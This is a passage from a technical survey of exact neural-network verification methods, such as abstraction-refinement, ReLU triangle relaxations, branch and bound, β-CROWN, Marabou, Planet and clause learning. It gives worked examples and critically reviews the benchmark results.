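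NARv uses the spurious counterexample to choose which of the permitted steps to undo, scoring each step by its "profit". For a frozen neuron, this is the gap between the constant and the neuron's true value on the counterexample. For a merged neuron, it is the gap between its value and the *sum* of the original neurons' values, which is an odd measure. In the example above, the original neurons have values 1 and 3 at (1, 1), and the merged neuron has value 5, so undoing the merge scores 1. Undoing the freeze also scores 1, although merging raised the output by 10 and freezing raised it by only 2. Two identical neurons would get a positive score even though splitting them gains nothing. These scores affect only the speed of the search.

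NARv keeps undoing steps until the counterexample no longer exceeds the threshold, and only then calls the solver again. It restores every neuron after finitely many steps, so it is exact whenever its back-end verifier is, apart from the doubt about the first hidden layer.

### What NARv gained

Liu and colleagues ran NARv with two exact solvers, Marabou and Planet. The table gives their results on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They ran 25 robustness queries for each limit on pixel changes and allowed ten hours per query. Each entry gives the average time in seconds, with the number of solved queries in brackets.

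| Largest pixel change | NARv with Marabou | Marabou alone | NARv with Planet | Planet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 (25) | 60 (25) | 119 (25) | 366 (25) |
| 0.03 | 972 (25) | 7,085 (22) | 260 (25) | 1,182 (25) |
| 0.04 | 2,458 (25) | 17,063 (15) | 454 (25) | 1,143 (25) |
| 0.05 | 8,057 (20) | 28,465 (7) | 586 (25) | 1,276 (25) |

The largest savings Liu and colleagues report, 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet, are for queries with changes of up to 0.03. On the easiest queries, NARv made Marabou slower. At 0.04 and 0.05, Planet alone was faster than NARv with Marabou, so the choice of solver could matter more than the abstraction.

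On a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Marabou solved 16 of 48 queries alone and 34 with NARv, while Planet solved 1 alone and 21 with NARv. These counts are more reliable than some of the average times. The averages generally count an unsolved query as ten hours, so if 9 of 12 queries go unsolved, the average should be at least 27,000 seconds. For two such cases of NARv with Planet, Liu and colleagues report averages of only 15,250 and 21,187 seconds.

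They also ran NARv with Marabou on the ACAS Xu queries they had used to compare CEGAR-NN's two starting points. For input changes of up to 0.01, NARv took 50 seconds on average, while CEGAR-NN took 12.6 times as long with the careful start and 27.6 times as long with full merging. (They report NARv as 11.6 and 26.6 times faster because they subtract its time before dividing.) As the allowed change grew to 0.04, CEGAR-NN solved fewer queries, but NARv always solved at least 881 out of 900. NARv's final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original.

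Liu and colleagues give no times for Marabou alone on these ACAS Xu queries, so the comparison shows that NARv improves on CEGAR-NN but not that abstraction saved time there. They also changed the preprocessing, removal steps and refinement together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Raising the threshold

Merging raises the network's output, and the verifier can sometimes compute a lower bound on the increase. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to tighten the query. If the merged network's output is at least d above the original's for every allowed input, the solver can check whether the merged output exceeds c + d instead of c. If it never does, the original output never exceeds c.

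Their example is y = 3R(10x) + 4R(x), with x between 20 and 21 and the query "y exceeds 800". The merged network is 7R(10x). The original output lies between 680 and 714, and the merged output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so CEGAR-NN gets a spurious counterexample straight away. But the merged output exceeds the original by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686. Adding this to the threshold raises it to 1,486, which the merged network never reaches, so the first round ends in UNSAT.

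In every round, their tool, CEGARETTE-NN, calculates d as max(0, l − u), where l is a lower bound on the merged network's output and u is an upper bound on the original network's output.

This way of calculating d helps only with queries that the bounds on the original network already settle. In the example, u is 714, which is already below 800, so the verifier doesn't need a merged network. If u is above c, a positive d doesn't help, because the new threshold, c + l − u, is below l. The merged network's output then exceeds the threshold for every allowed input, and the solver has to answer SAT. For the query "y exceeds 700", the threshold rises to 1,386, but the merged output is never below 1,400.

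Directly bounding the difference between the two outputs would avoid this problem. In the example, the difference is 36x, which is at least 720, so the threshold for "y exceeds 700" would be 1,420. This would exclude every x below about 20.29.

CEGARETTE-NN nevertheless solved many more queries than CEGAR-NN. On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with a two-hour limit, it solved 851, while CEGAR-NN solved 397. On three MNIST networks with 144 to 320 hidden neurons and a three-day limit, it solved 1,823 queries and CEGAR-NN solved 1,221, although CEGARETTE-NN did worse on one of the networks. Among the queries both tools solved, CEGARETTE-NN needed fewer refinement steps on 469, and CEGAR-NN needed fewer on 80.

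Cohen and colleagues credit the tighter queries with preventing spurious counterexamples. The formula for d suggests a simpler explanation, which is that CEGARETTE-NN bounds the original network's output and CEGAR-NN doesn't. Their comparison of bounding methods is consistent with this. With the crudest method, CEGARETTE-NN solved 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN. With two tighter methods, it solved 833 and 851. Checking the bounds first and then running CEGAR-NN should give about the same benefit.

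The method is exact if the solver is exact, because once refinement has restored the whole network, d is 0 and the solver runs on the original query.

### Keeping what the solver has learned

A refinement may change only one neuron, but the solver then repeats its entire search. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses some results from the earlier search. As the solver splits ReLUs into their two phases, it finds combinations of phases that allow no counterexample, and some of these combinations can still be ruled out in the refined network.

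Suppose v is an inc neuron that replaced v₁ and v₂, and the solver has proved that the merged network has no counterexample in which v is active. By their theorem, the refined network then has no counterexample in which v₁ and v₂ are both active. If the solver later makes v₁ active, it can set v₂ to inactive without a case split. For a dec neuron, the phases are reversed. If the merged network has no counterexample in which v is inactive, then the refined network has none in which v₁ and v₂ are both inactive.

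The proof relies on the merged network's output being at least as high as the refined network's, so any counterexample for the refined network is also one for the merged network. If the incoming values are nonnegative, the merge rule also makes v's input at least as large as v₁'s and v₂'s, so v is active whenever either of them is. This supports the stronger conclusion that both v₁ and v₂ are inactive in any counterexample, and the solver could settle both phases at once.

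Solvers make most of these discoveries deep in the search, after fixing the phases of other neurons. Such a discovery carries over only if the solver has made the same splits in the earlier layers and elsewhere in the same layer, and has set every inc neuron in later layers to active and every dec neuron there to inactive. Refinement can lower the values of later inc neurons, so an inc neuron that is active in the refined network was also active in the merged network, but an inactive one may have been active before. The conditions are easiest to meet in the last hidden layer because no hidden layers follow it.

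Elboher, Cohen and Katz built this into Marabou and called the result AR⁴. It is exact, but using another solver in place of Marabou would require similar changes to that solver. AR⁴ always undoes the most recent merge, which keeps the order safe. A spurious counterexample therefore determines when AR⁴ refines the network but not which neuron it splits, much as in Pulina and Tacchella's tool.

AR⁴ improved modestly on CEGAR-NN. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, AR⁴ timed out on 102 and CEGAR-NN on 125. AR⁴ was more than five seconds faster on 188 queries and more than five seconds slower on 119. It visited 5.6 states of the search tree on average instead of 7.2, a reduction of 21.5%. The extra bookkeeping took 82 seconds out of an average of 885. Search trees this small leave little to reuse, so the method may be more useful on queries that need many splits.

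These results also cast doubt on comparisons across papers. CEGAR-NN solved 784 of the 900 robustness queries here but only 397 in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, although both papers describe 20 robustness properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, a two-hour limit and the same processor model. The queries or the settings must have differed in some other way.

### Cutting convolutional networks

Networks for images often begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer and all neurons share the same weights. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each patch, often come between them. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, take advantage of the small patches.

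The tool Cnn-Abs finds the last convolutional or pooling layer before the fully connected part of the network. It calculates bounds for the neurons in that layer and cuts their incoming edges. The cut neurons become extra inputs that can take any value within their bounds, and the tool deletes any earlier neurons that no longer lead to the output. To refine the network, it reconnects some of the cut neurons and restores the earlier neurons they depend on. When each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before it, this restores only part of each earlier layer. In a fully connected network, reconnecting a single neuron could bring back almost everything before it.

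Cutting doesn't need inc and dec labels, because the solver can choose the worst value in the range. But it loses the relationships between neurons' values. In an example by Ostrovsky and colleagues, two neurons both equal the input x, which lies in [−1, 1], and cancel out, so the output is always 0. If one of them can take any value in [−1, 1], the output can reach 2.

The tool ranks the cut neurons to decide which to reconnect first. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five rankings, such as by how close a neuron is to the centre of its layer or by its average value for images of the same class. None of the five uses the spurious counterexample. The choice of ranking made little difference in a test that also included a random ranking.

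They then compared Cnn-Abs with Marabou alone on 900 robustness queries, with a one-hour limit, using three MNIST networks of 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. Cnn-Abs solved 13% more queries, and on those that both solved, its mean time was 15.7% lower and its median time 24.6% lower. Nearly all the benefit was on UNSAT queries, including 61 on which Marabou timed out. On SAT queries the two performed about equally, and Cnn-Abs often had to restore the whole network before it found a genuine counterexample. Because Cnn-Abs can always restore the whole network, it is exact if its underlying solver is exact.

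### Merging neurons that behave alike

CEGAR-NN's merged neurons can have values far from those of the neurons they replace, because each merged neuron takes the most extreme weight on every edge. Another approach is to merge neurons whose values are close and account for the remaining error separately.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a sample of inputs through the network and records each neuron's values. It then groups neurons with similar values using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In each group, it keeps one neuron with its incoming weights, transfers the other neurons' outgoing weights to it, and deletes those other neurons.

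The smaller network's output can be higher or lower than the original's, so a proof for the smaller network may not hold for the original. To transfer proofs, Ashok and colleagues measure how far each neuron is from the one that replaces it, and widen the bounds on the smaller network by these distances. The bounds come from DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can fail to decide a query. Ashok and colleagues call the transfer sound, but they measure the distances only on the sampled inputs.

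The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) shows why this isn't enough. Its two neurons have equal values at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. If only these points are sampled, the measured distance is 0, and the merged network outputs 0 everywhere. The widened bounds would then imply that y never exceeds 0.4, although it reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5.

In experiments by Ashok and colleagues, DeepAbstract saved some time when it removed few neurons. On an MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After DeepAbstract had removed 14.7% of the neurons, the proofs carried over to the original network for 195 images, and the whole process took 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, they carried over for only 63 images, and with 19.4% removed, for none. Many more neurons could be removed with little loss of accuracy. A network with six layers of 1,000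 neurons lost 61.7% of them while its accuracy fell by only 0.01%. DeepAbstract is not exact, because it relies on DeepPoly, which isn't exact, and has no refinement loop, though Ashok and colleagues suggest adding one.

Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff developed a related method that avoids the problem with samples. It uses CORA, a toolbox that calculates sets containing all the values a system can reach. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method merges neurons that behave alike over the whole set of allowed inputs, such as sigmoid neurons that always output nearly 1. The reduced network represents the merging error as a set, so its output is a set that contains the original network's output. The method works for several outputs at once and needs no inc or dec labels.

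Bassan and colleagues use these reduced networks to explain why a classifier gave an image a particular label. They look for a set of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantees the label however the other pixels change within a given distance. The set is minimal if freeing any one of its pixels breaks the guarantee. The standard method starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time, with one verification query per pixel, so a 28 × 28 MNIST image needs 784 queries.

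Their method first runs each query on a reduced network. If the label is still guaranteed there, the pixel can be freed. Otherwise, the method tests the counterexample on the original network. If it is genuine, the pixel must stay fixed, and if it is spurious, the method refines the reduced network and runs the query again. A very small network is often enough for the early queries, which are easy because most pixels are still fixed. As more pixels become free, the queries get harder and the network grows.

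| Images | Original network only | With reduced networks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

These are average times per image over 100 images. The new method also gives smaller explanations when stopped early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, an average of 204 pixels remained in the explanation, compared with 409 for the standard method. Anchors and SIS, two methods that use sampling instead of verification, produced explanations that guaranteed the label for at most a quarter of the images.

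Any proof on a reduced network also holds for the original, so the guarantee holds even if the verifier is not exact. But minimality requires an exact verifier, because a pixel that may not be needed stays in the explanation if the verifier can neither prove it unnecessary nor find a genuine counterexample.

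## Relaxing each ReLU and splitting it into cases

An exact verifier can also keep the network at its full size and relax only its ReLUs, which turns the query into a linear program. If the linear program yields a spurious counterexample, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase, in which that ReLU is exact.

### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU with input z and output a, and suppose the verifier knows that z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the phase is settled and the ReLU is already linear. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Its graph runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up the diagonal to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing this bent line is the triangle with those three corners, and each side gives one inequality:

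- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities come from the two linear pieces of the ReLU. The third comes from the line between (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used these inequalities in an exact verifier called Planet.

The error is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to |l|u/(u − l). Tighter bounds l and u make the triangle smaller and reduce this error. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to find bounds, passing ranges through the network one layer at a time. A verifier can tighten these bounds by solving two linear programs per neuron, one to minimise its input and one to maximise it.

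### The query as a linear program

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so once triangles replace the unstable ReLUs, all the constraints are linear and a solver can find the largest y they allow. If this relaxed maximum is at most c, the query is UNSAT. Otherwise, the verifier tests the maximising input on the real network.

In the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with x in [−1, 1], the two ReLUs receive values in [−1, 1] and [−3, 1]. With a₁ and a₂ for their outputs, the linear program is to maximise a₁ − a₂ subject to:

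- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x and a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 2x − 1 and a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2

The relaxed output is largest when a₁ is as high as possible and a₂ is as low as possible. This gives (x + 1)/2 for x up to 0.5 and (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x beyond that. The peak is 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true output is 0.5.

This settles the query "y exceeds 0.8", which boxes alone could not settle because they only show that y is at most 1. The point x = 0.5 is a genuine counterexample for "y exceeds 0.4" but a spurious one for "y exceeds 0.6", where the verifier has to refine.

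### Splitting a ReLU

To refine, the verifier chooses an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two. One adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and a = z, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and a = 0. The verifier can then recompute the bounds of the other neurons, since each problem covers fewer inputs. The table shows the relaxed maximum for each possible split of the small network, with and without recomputing the bounds.

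| ReLU split | Phase | Inputs | Maximum with old bounds | Maximum with new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| second | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Splitting the first ReLU proves that y never exceeds 0.6, whether or not the verifier updates the bounds. Splitting the second ReLU without updating the bounds doesn't help, because at x = 0.5 the relaxation already has the correct value of a₂, and all the error comes from the first ReLU's triangle.

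The second split helps only indirectly, by narrowing the range of x. In the inactive case, x is at most 0.5, so the upper side of the first triangle becomes (x + 1)/3, which is 0.5 at x = 0.5. In the active case, x is at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is always active and needs no triangle.

### Why the search ends

If the relaxed maximum of a new problem is still above c and its maximising input is spurious, the verifier splits again. If n neurons are unstable at the start, no branch has more than n splits, because each split settles one of them for good. The whole search therefore has at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 problems.

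The two phases cover every input of the problem being split (an input with z = 0 belongs to both), so a split can't lose a counterexample. The verifier discards a problem only if its relaxed maximum is at most c, so a discarded problem contains no counterexample. Once every phase on a branch is fixed, the linear program describes the network exactly, so if its maximum exceeds c, the maximising input is a counterexample. If the verifier discards every problem, there is no counterexample.

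This argument works for any order of splits and doesn't require tight bounds, which only shorten the search. A verifier that never recomputed its bounds might split the second ReLU of the small network to no effect, but it would then split the first and finish.

### Propagating lines instead of solving linear programs

A search can involve many thousands of linear programs. Li and colleagues point out that linear program solvers typically run on ordinary processors, which are slower than a graphics processor (GPU) that handles thousands of subproblems at once. Linear bound propagation does not need these solvers. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on a well-known version called CROWN.

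To bound y from above, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. If a ReLU's output has a positive weight, CROWN replaces it with the upper side of its triangle. If the weight is negative, CROWN uses the line αz, which lies on or below the ReLU for any α from 0 to 1. The result is linear in the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can repeat the step until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

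For the small network, this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = (½ − 2α)x + ½ + α.

Over [−1, 1], the right-hand side is at most 1 if α = 0 and at most 3 if α = 1. At α = ¼ the x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.75, the same bound the linear program gives. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop tuning the slopes at any point.

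CROWN's computation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU. According to Wang and colleagues, CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

### Bounds that take the splits into account

Once the search splits a ReLU, plain propagation can replace that ReLU with the correct line, but it still maximises over the whole input box, including inputs that belong to the other phase.

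In one case, the second ReLU is inactive and the first has the new upper bound (x + 1)/3. Over [−1, 1], this bound reaches 2/3 at x = 1, so plain propagation can't prove that y stays below 0.6. But this case requires 2x − 1 ≤ 0, which excludes x = 1.

Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, adds β(1 − 2x) to the bound, where β is zero or positive. The added term is never negative for inputs in this case, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1/6, the x terms cancel again:

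(x + 1)/3 + (1 − 2x)/6 = ½.

This is enough to prove the property. With a single input, the verifier could shrink the box to [−1, 0.5], but with several inputs, a split usually cuts the box at an angle and leaves a region that is not a box. β is a Lagrange multiplier, and β-CROWN uses one per split and tunes them together with the slopes α in a few gradient steps.

With the best possible multipliers, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program that includes the split constraints. It can give a tighter bound by also tuning the bounds of intermediate neurons, which the usual linear program keeps fixed. On a standard set of CIFAR-10 queries, Wang and colleagues found their exact verifier up to three orders of magnitude faster than one based on linear programs.

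The split constraints are essential at a fully split leaf, where every ReLU's phase is fixed. Suppose the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active. No input satisfies both constraints, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. Plain propagation ignores these constraints and maximises y = 1 − 2x over the whole box, which gives 3. Since 3 is above 0.6 and no ReLU is left to split, the verifier cannot rule out this case.

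A solver that relies on bound propagation must therefore add an exact check at such a leaf. The simplest is a linear program, which either shows that no input belongs to the case or returns the true maximum and an input that attains it. Multipliers can also tighten the bound. Here, adding 1 × (2x − 1) lowers it to 0. But a few gradient steps don't always find good multipliers, and a bound above c is not itself a counterexample.

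### Reluplex and Marabou

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that exact verifiers that look quite different all follow one pattern, called branch and bound. Each verifier bounds the output of a subproblem, discards the subproblem if the bound proves it safe, and otherwise splits it. They differ in how they compute bounds, what they split, and which subproblem they take next.

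Reluplex postpones its splits by first trying to repair a candidate solution, which gives every variable a value but may violate some constraints. It repairs the linear constraints using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Then it picks a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input and changes one of the two, which may break a linear constraint again. If the values eventually satisfy every linear constraint and every ReLU, they describe a genuine counterexample. Since the repairs might never end, Reluplex splits any ReLU that it has repaired too often.

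For the query "y exceeds 0.4" on the small network, such a run could start with x = 0 and y = 0. To raise y to 0.45, the solver sets a₁ to 0.45. The first ReLU's input is still 0, so the solver changes x to 0.45. Now 2x − 1 is −0.1, which agrees with a₂ = 0, so the solver has found a counterexample without splitting any ReLU.

To check whether y can exceed 0.6, the solver might set a₁ and then x to 0.65. Then 2x − 1 is 0.3, so a₂ has to rise to 0.3, and y falls to 0.35. Raising x further only lowers y. After several failed repairs, the solver splits the first ReLU and finds that the linear constraints are contradictory in both phases.

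Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than the triangle. It replaces the sloping upper side with the flat limit a ≤ u, which would raise the small network's relaxed maximum from 0.75 to 1.

Its successor, Marabou, also represents a query as linear constraints, bounds and a list of ReLUs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou derives new bounds as it runs. For example, once it has proved that a ReLU's input is never negative, it records that the output equals the input. Marabou can also divide a hard query into many subqueries for parallel workers.

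### Planet

Planet uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values satisfying a logical formula, to choose phases one at a time. After each choice, Planet propagates the bounds through the network to check whether other phases follow, which takes time proportional to the network's size. It then solves a linear program with triangles for the ReLUs whose phases are not yet fixed. If the linear program has no solution, Planet rules out every way of completing the current choice of phases.

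Before the search starts, Ehlers adds the query to the linear program and recomputes every neuron's bounds. The bounds then have to hold only for possible counterexamples, which can make them much tighter. On the small network, a relaxed output of at least 0.6 requires (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.6 and 1.5 − 1.5x ≥ 0.6, so x must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. In that range, the first ReLU is always active and the relaxed maximum drops to 0.5, which proves the property without a split.

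Planet reports SAT only after settling every phase. It doesn't run the linear program's solutions through the real network, so it can miss a counterexample that one of those solutions already provides.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Two general-purpose solvers, Gurobi and Yices, were impractically slow on the plain queries. With the triangle constraints added, both became much faster and Gurobi beat Planet on most queries, so the relaxation contributed more than Planet's specialised search did.

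He also used Planet to search for images that a small MNIST network would classify as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. Planet found one for a margin of 20 in about four and a half minutes and one for a margin of 30 in 33 minutes. It proved in less than five minutes that no image reaches a margin of 50, but at a margin of 35 it had produced no answer after four hours. Queries become hard when the threshold is close to the true maximum, because separating the two then requires a very tight relaxation.

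### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues use an encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake that gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the second line forces a to be 0. If δ = 1, the third line gives a ≤ z, so a must equal z. The encoding is exact, and the verifier can solve it with an off-the-shelf optimiser such as Gurobi.

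The optimiser first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle again. The second line gives δ ≥ a/u. Because l is negative, substituting this into the third line gives a ≤ z − l + la/u, which rearranges to a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Requiring δ to be 0 or 1 is the same as splitting the ReLU. Tight values of l and u matter as much here, so Bunel and colleagues took them from Planet's relaxation rather than interval arithmetic.

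### What branch and bound gained from better bounds

Bunel and colleagues also built their own verifiers, which recompute all the bounds after every split and always take the subproblem with the worst bound next. They compared these with existing tools on 188 ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex, the best of the older tools, solved 79.26% of them within two hours. Their best verifier solved 98.40% within one hour, and it reached 79.26% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex did.

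Planet needed 0.0015 seconds per subproblem and Reluplex 0.3 seconds, while the new verifiers took 1.7 to 2.1 seconds. The extra time was worthwhile because the new verifiers had far fewer subproblems to explore. One of them, reluBaB, splits ReLUs and uses triangles as Planet does, but did much better. Bunel and colleagues attribute the difference to the recomputed bounds, which have a greater effect in deeper networks. The second split in the small example shows the same effect.

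Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and reduced the computation each subproblem needs. Their method, β-CROWN, keeps the branch-and-bound search but handles many subproblems in parallel, with bounds close to those of a linear program. It works with any rule for choosing the next ReLU to split, including rules based on the spurious counterexample.

### Learning from dead ends

A search through phases can reach the same contradiction many times. Suppose the query is "y exceeds 0.6" and the verifier makes the second ReLU active and then the first inactive. It finds no counterexample and backtracks. If it records only that this pair of phases fails, it may later try making both ReLUs inactive. That must also fail, because y is never positive when the first ReLU is inactive, whatever the phase of the second.

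Clause learning records such failures as clauses, which are conditions that every counterexample must meet. In this case, the clause is "the first ReLU is active". Shorter clauses are more useful because they exclude more combinations of phases. With n ReLUs, a clause that mentions k of them excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ combinations.

Planet shortens its clauses by finding which phases cause the contradiction. It allows every chosen phase to be violated and minimises the total violation. It then enforces the phase with the largest violation and repeats the process until the enforced phases are contradictory on their own, and only these phases go into the clause. Each contradiction requires solving several extra linear programs.

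PICID, the tool that Isac and colleagues built on top of Marabou, derives the clause from the proof of the contradiction. When a linear program has no solution, the solver can provide multipliers that combine its equations into an impossible statement (Farkas' lemma). For the case above, the single equation a₁ − a₂ − y = 0 is enough. The inactive first ReLU gives a₁ ≤ 0, every ReLU gives a₂ ≥ 0, and the query gives y ≥ 0.6, so the left-hand side is at most −0.6 and can't be 0.

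PICID checks where each of these bounds came from. It ignores bounds that come from the query or the network. If a bound came from a split, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause. If it derived the bound from other bounds, it checks those in the same way. Here the only split it finds is on the first ReLU, so the clause is "the first ReLU is active", even though the verifier had also fixed the second.

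Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. They allowed 90 minutes per query for the two larger benchmarks and 30 minutes for the language benchmark, SafeNLP. Each entry gives the number of SAT and UNSAT queries solved.

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 40 / 82 | 42 / 95 | 45 / 110 |
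| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 578 / 202 | 620 / 246 | 632 / 263 |
| MNIST | 540 | 36 / 165 | 25 / 209 | 54 / 215 |

On UNSAT queries that all the methods solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average, even without the extra cores. Results on SAT queries were mixed, and PICID solved fewer of them than Marabou on MNIST. Clauses exclude combinations that contain no counterexample, so it makes sense that they help most on UNSAT queries, where the verifier has to exclude every combination. PICID also introduced a new SAT solver and a different rule for choosing splits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clauses.

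NeuralSAT combines clause learning with fast approximate bounds. In the same tests, it solved 45 SAT and 135 UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu, more than PICID solved with 16 cores. Isac and colleagues leave such bounds out because the bounds are hard to prove in detail. Learning and managing clauses also takes time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) reduce this time in *DeepCDCL* by doing the work asynchronously, and report significant speed-ups in most of their ACAS Xu and MNIST tests.

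### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the set of allowed inputs, for example by halving the box along its longest side. On the small network, halving [−1, 1] gives [−1, 0] and [0, 1], which happens to be the same as splitting the first ReLU.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compares splitting the input box with splitting a ReLU into cases. Each half of a split box is another box, so the verifier needs no extra constraints and never creates a case that contains no inputs. A smaller box also makes it easy to tighten the bounds of all neurons, starting with the first layer, whereas splitting a ReLU deep in the network doesn't easily improve the bounds in earlier layers.

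The main argument against splitting input ranges is that it scales poorly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each ACAS Xu input once produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴. Halving the range of a single pixel barely changes the bounds of any neuron, and choosing the best input to halve takes longer as the number of inputs grows. For convolutional image networks, Bunel and colleagues therefore split ReLUs instead, choosing the one with the largest estimated improvement in the bound.

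In the 2017 experiments on ACAS Xu, it made little difference whether the verifier halved the input box's longest side or split ReLUs. But input splitting helped indirectly. Because every subproblem was a box, the verifier could quickly estimate the bounds for each possible split and choose the best one, which reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of ten.

Input splitting also lacks the termination guarantee of phase splitting. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed with two separate neurons, is always 0, so the query "y exceeds 0" for x in [−1, 2] is UNSAT. But on any box [l, u] with 0 in its interior, the triangles allow a positive output of |l|u/(u − l) at x = 0. Repeated halving cuts at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never at 0, so one box always remains unresolved. Splitting the first ReLU proves the query UNSAT immediately.

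This can only happen when the true maximum equals the threshold. If the maximum is below the threshold, the bounds on sufficiently small boxes are tight enough to prove it. Optimisers avoid the problem by stopping when their upper and lower bounds are within a small tolerance of each other, but then the answer is no longer exact.

So halving the input box is better for networks with few inputs and many unstable neurons, and phase splitting is better for images and other large inputs. A verifier can also combine them by halving the input box until few neurons are unstable and then splitting those neurons, which restores the guarantee.

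### Computing the linear pieces on demand

A branch-and-bound search normally discards its subproblems once it has an answer. In *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead keep the linear pieces that the search finds and reuse them to answer other questions.

The method represents the network as an expression made of sums and maxima, with ReLU(z) as max(z, 0), and expands it only where necessary. When it needs the phase of a ReLU on some region of inputs, it first bounds z there. If the bounds show that only one phase is possible, it drops the other. Otherwise, it splits that region along the boundary z = 0 and leaves all other regions unchanged. It stores each boundary once, in a library that all regions share.

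The method splits on a ReLU only when its input z is already a linear function on the region, so every region stays convex. Ordinary phase splitting can fix the phase of a ReLU deep in the network before the phases of earlier ones are fixed, and the inputs that fall in each case may form a nonconvex or even disconnected set.

Throughout the search, the method maintains a lower and an upper function that bound the network's output. Splitting never loosens these bounds, and both equal the network's output on any region where every relevant ReLU's phase is settled. After k splits there are at most k + 1 regions. If time runs out, the regions where the bounds are exact remain usable, for instance to find the network's steepest slope on part of the input set or to check whether two networks agree there. Duan and colleagues tested a minimal prototype, which reproduced the network's outputs to machine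 precision on the regions it had refined.

The method's basic rules bound each term of a sum separately, which gives looser bounds than a linear program over triangles. For the small network, they give a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1. Splitting the second ReLU then proves that y never exceeds 0.6, but splitting the first does not, because the bound for x between 0 and 1 is still 1. The triangles lower that bound to 0.5. The method can switch to tighter bounds at any time, but these take more computation.

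The search algorithm, as Duan and colleagues write it, can also fail to decide a query, because it reports a counterexample only when every input in a region breaks the property. For the query "y exceeds 0.4", the region from 0 to 0.5 has y = x, so it contains both safe inputs and counterexamples. The algorithm can therefore neither discard the region nor report SAT, and it has no ReLU left to split there. Testing the input with the highest output in each fully split region, here x = 0.5, would fix this.

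## Choosing the next case split from a spurious counterexample

Splitting ReLUs in any order settles a query, but the order can determine whether the search takes three subproblems or millions. Most verifiers choose the next ReLU using a general estimate of how much a split would help. Li and colleagues' DRG-BaB method chooses it from the spurious counterexample instead, which makes branch and bound a form of CEGAR.

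### Why the order matters

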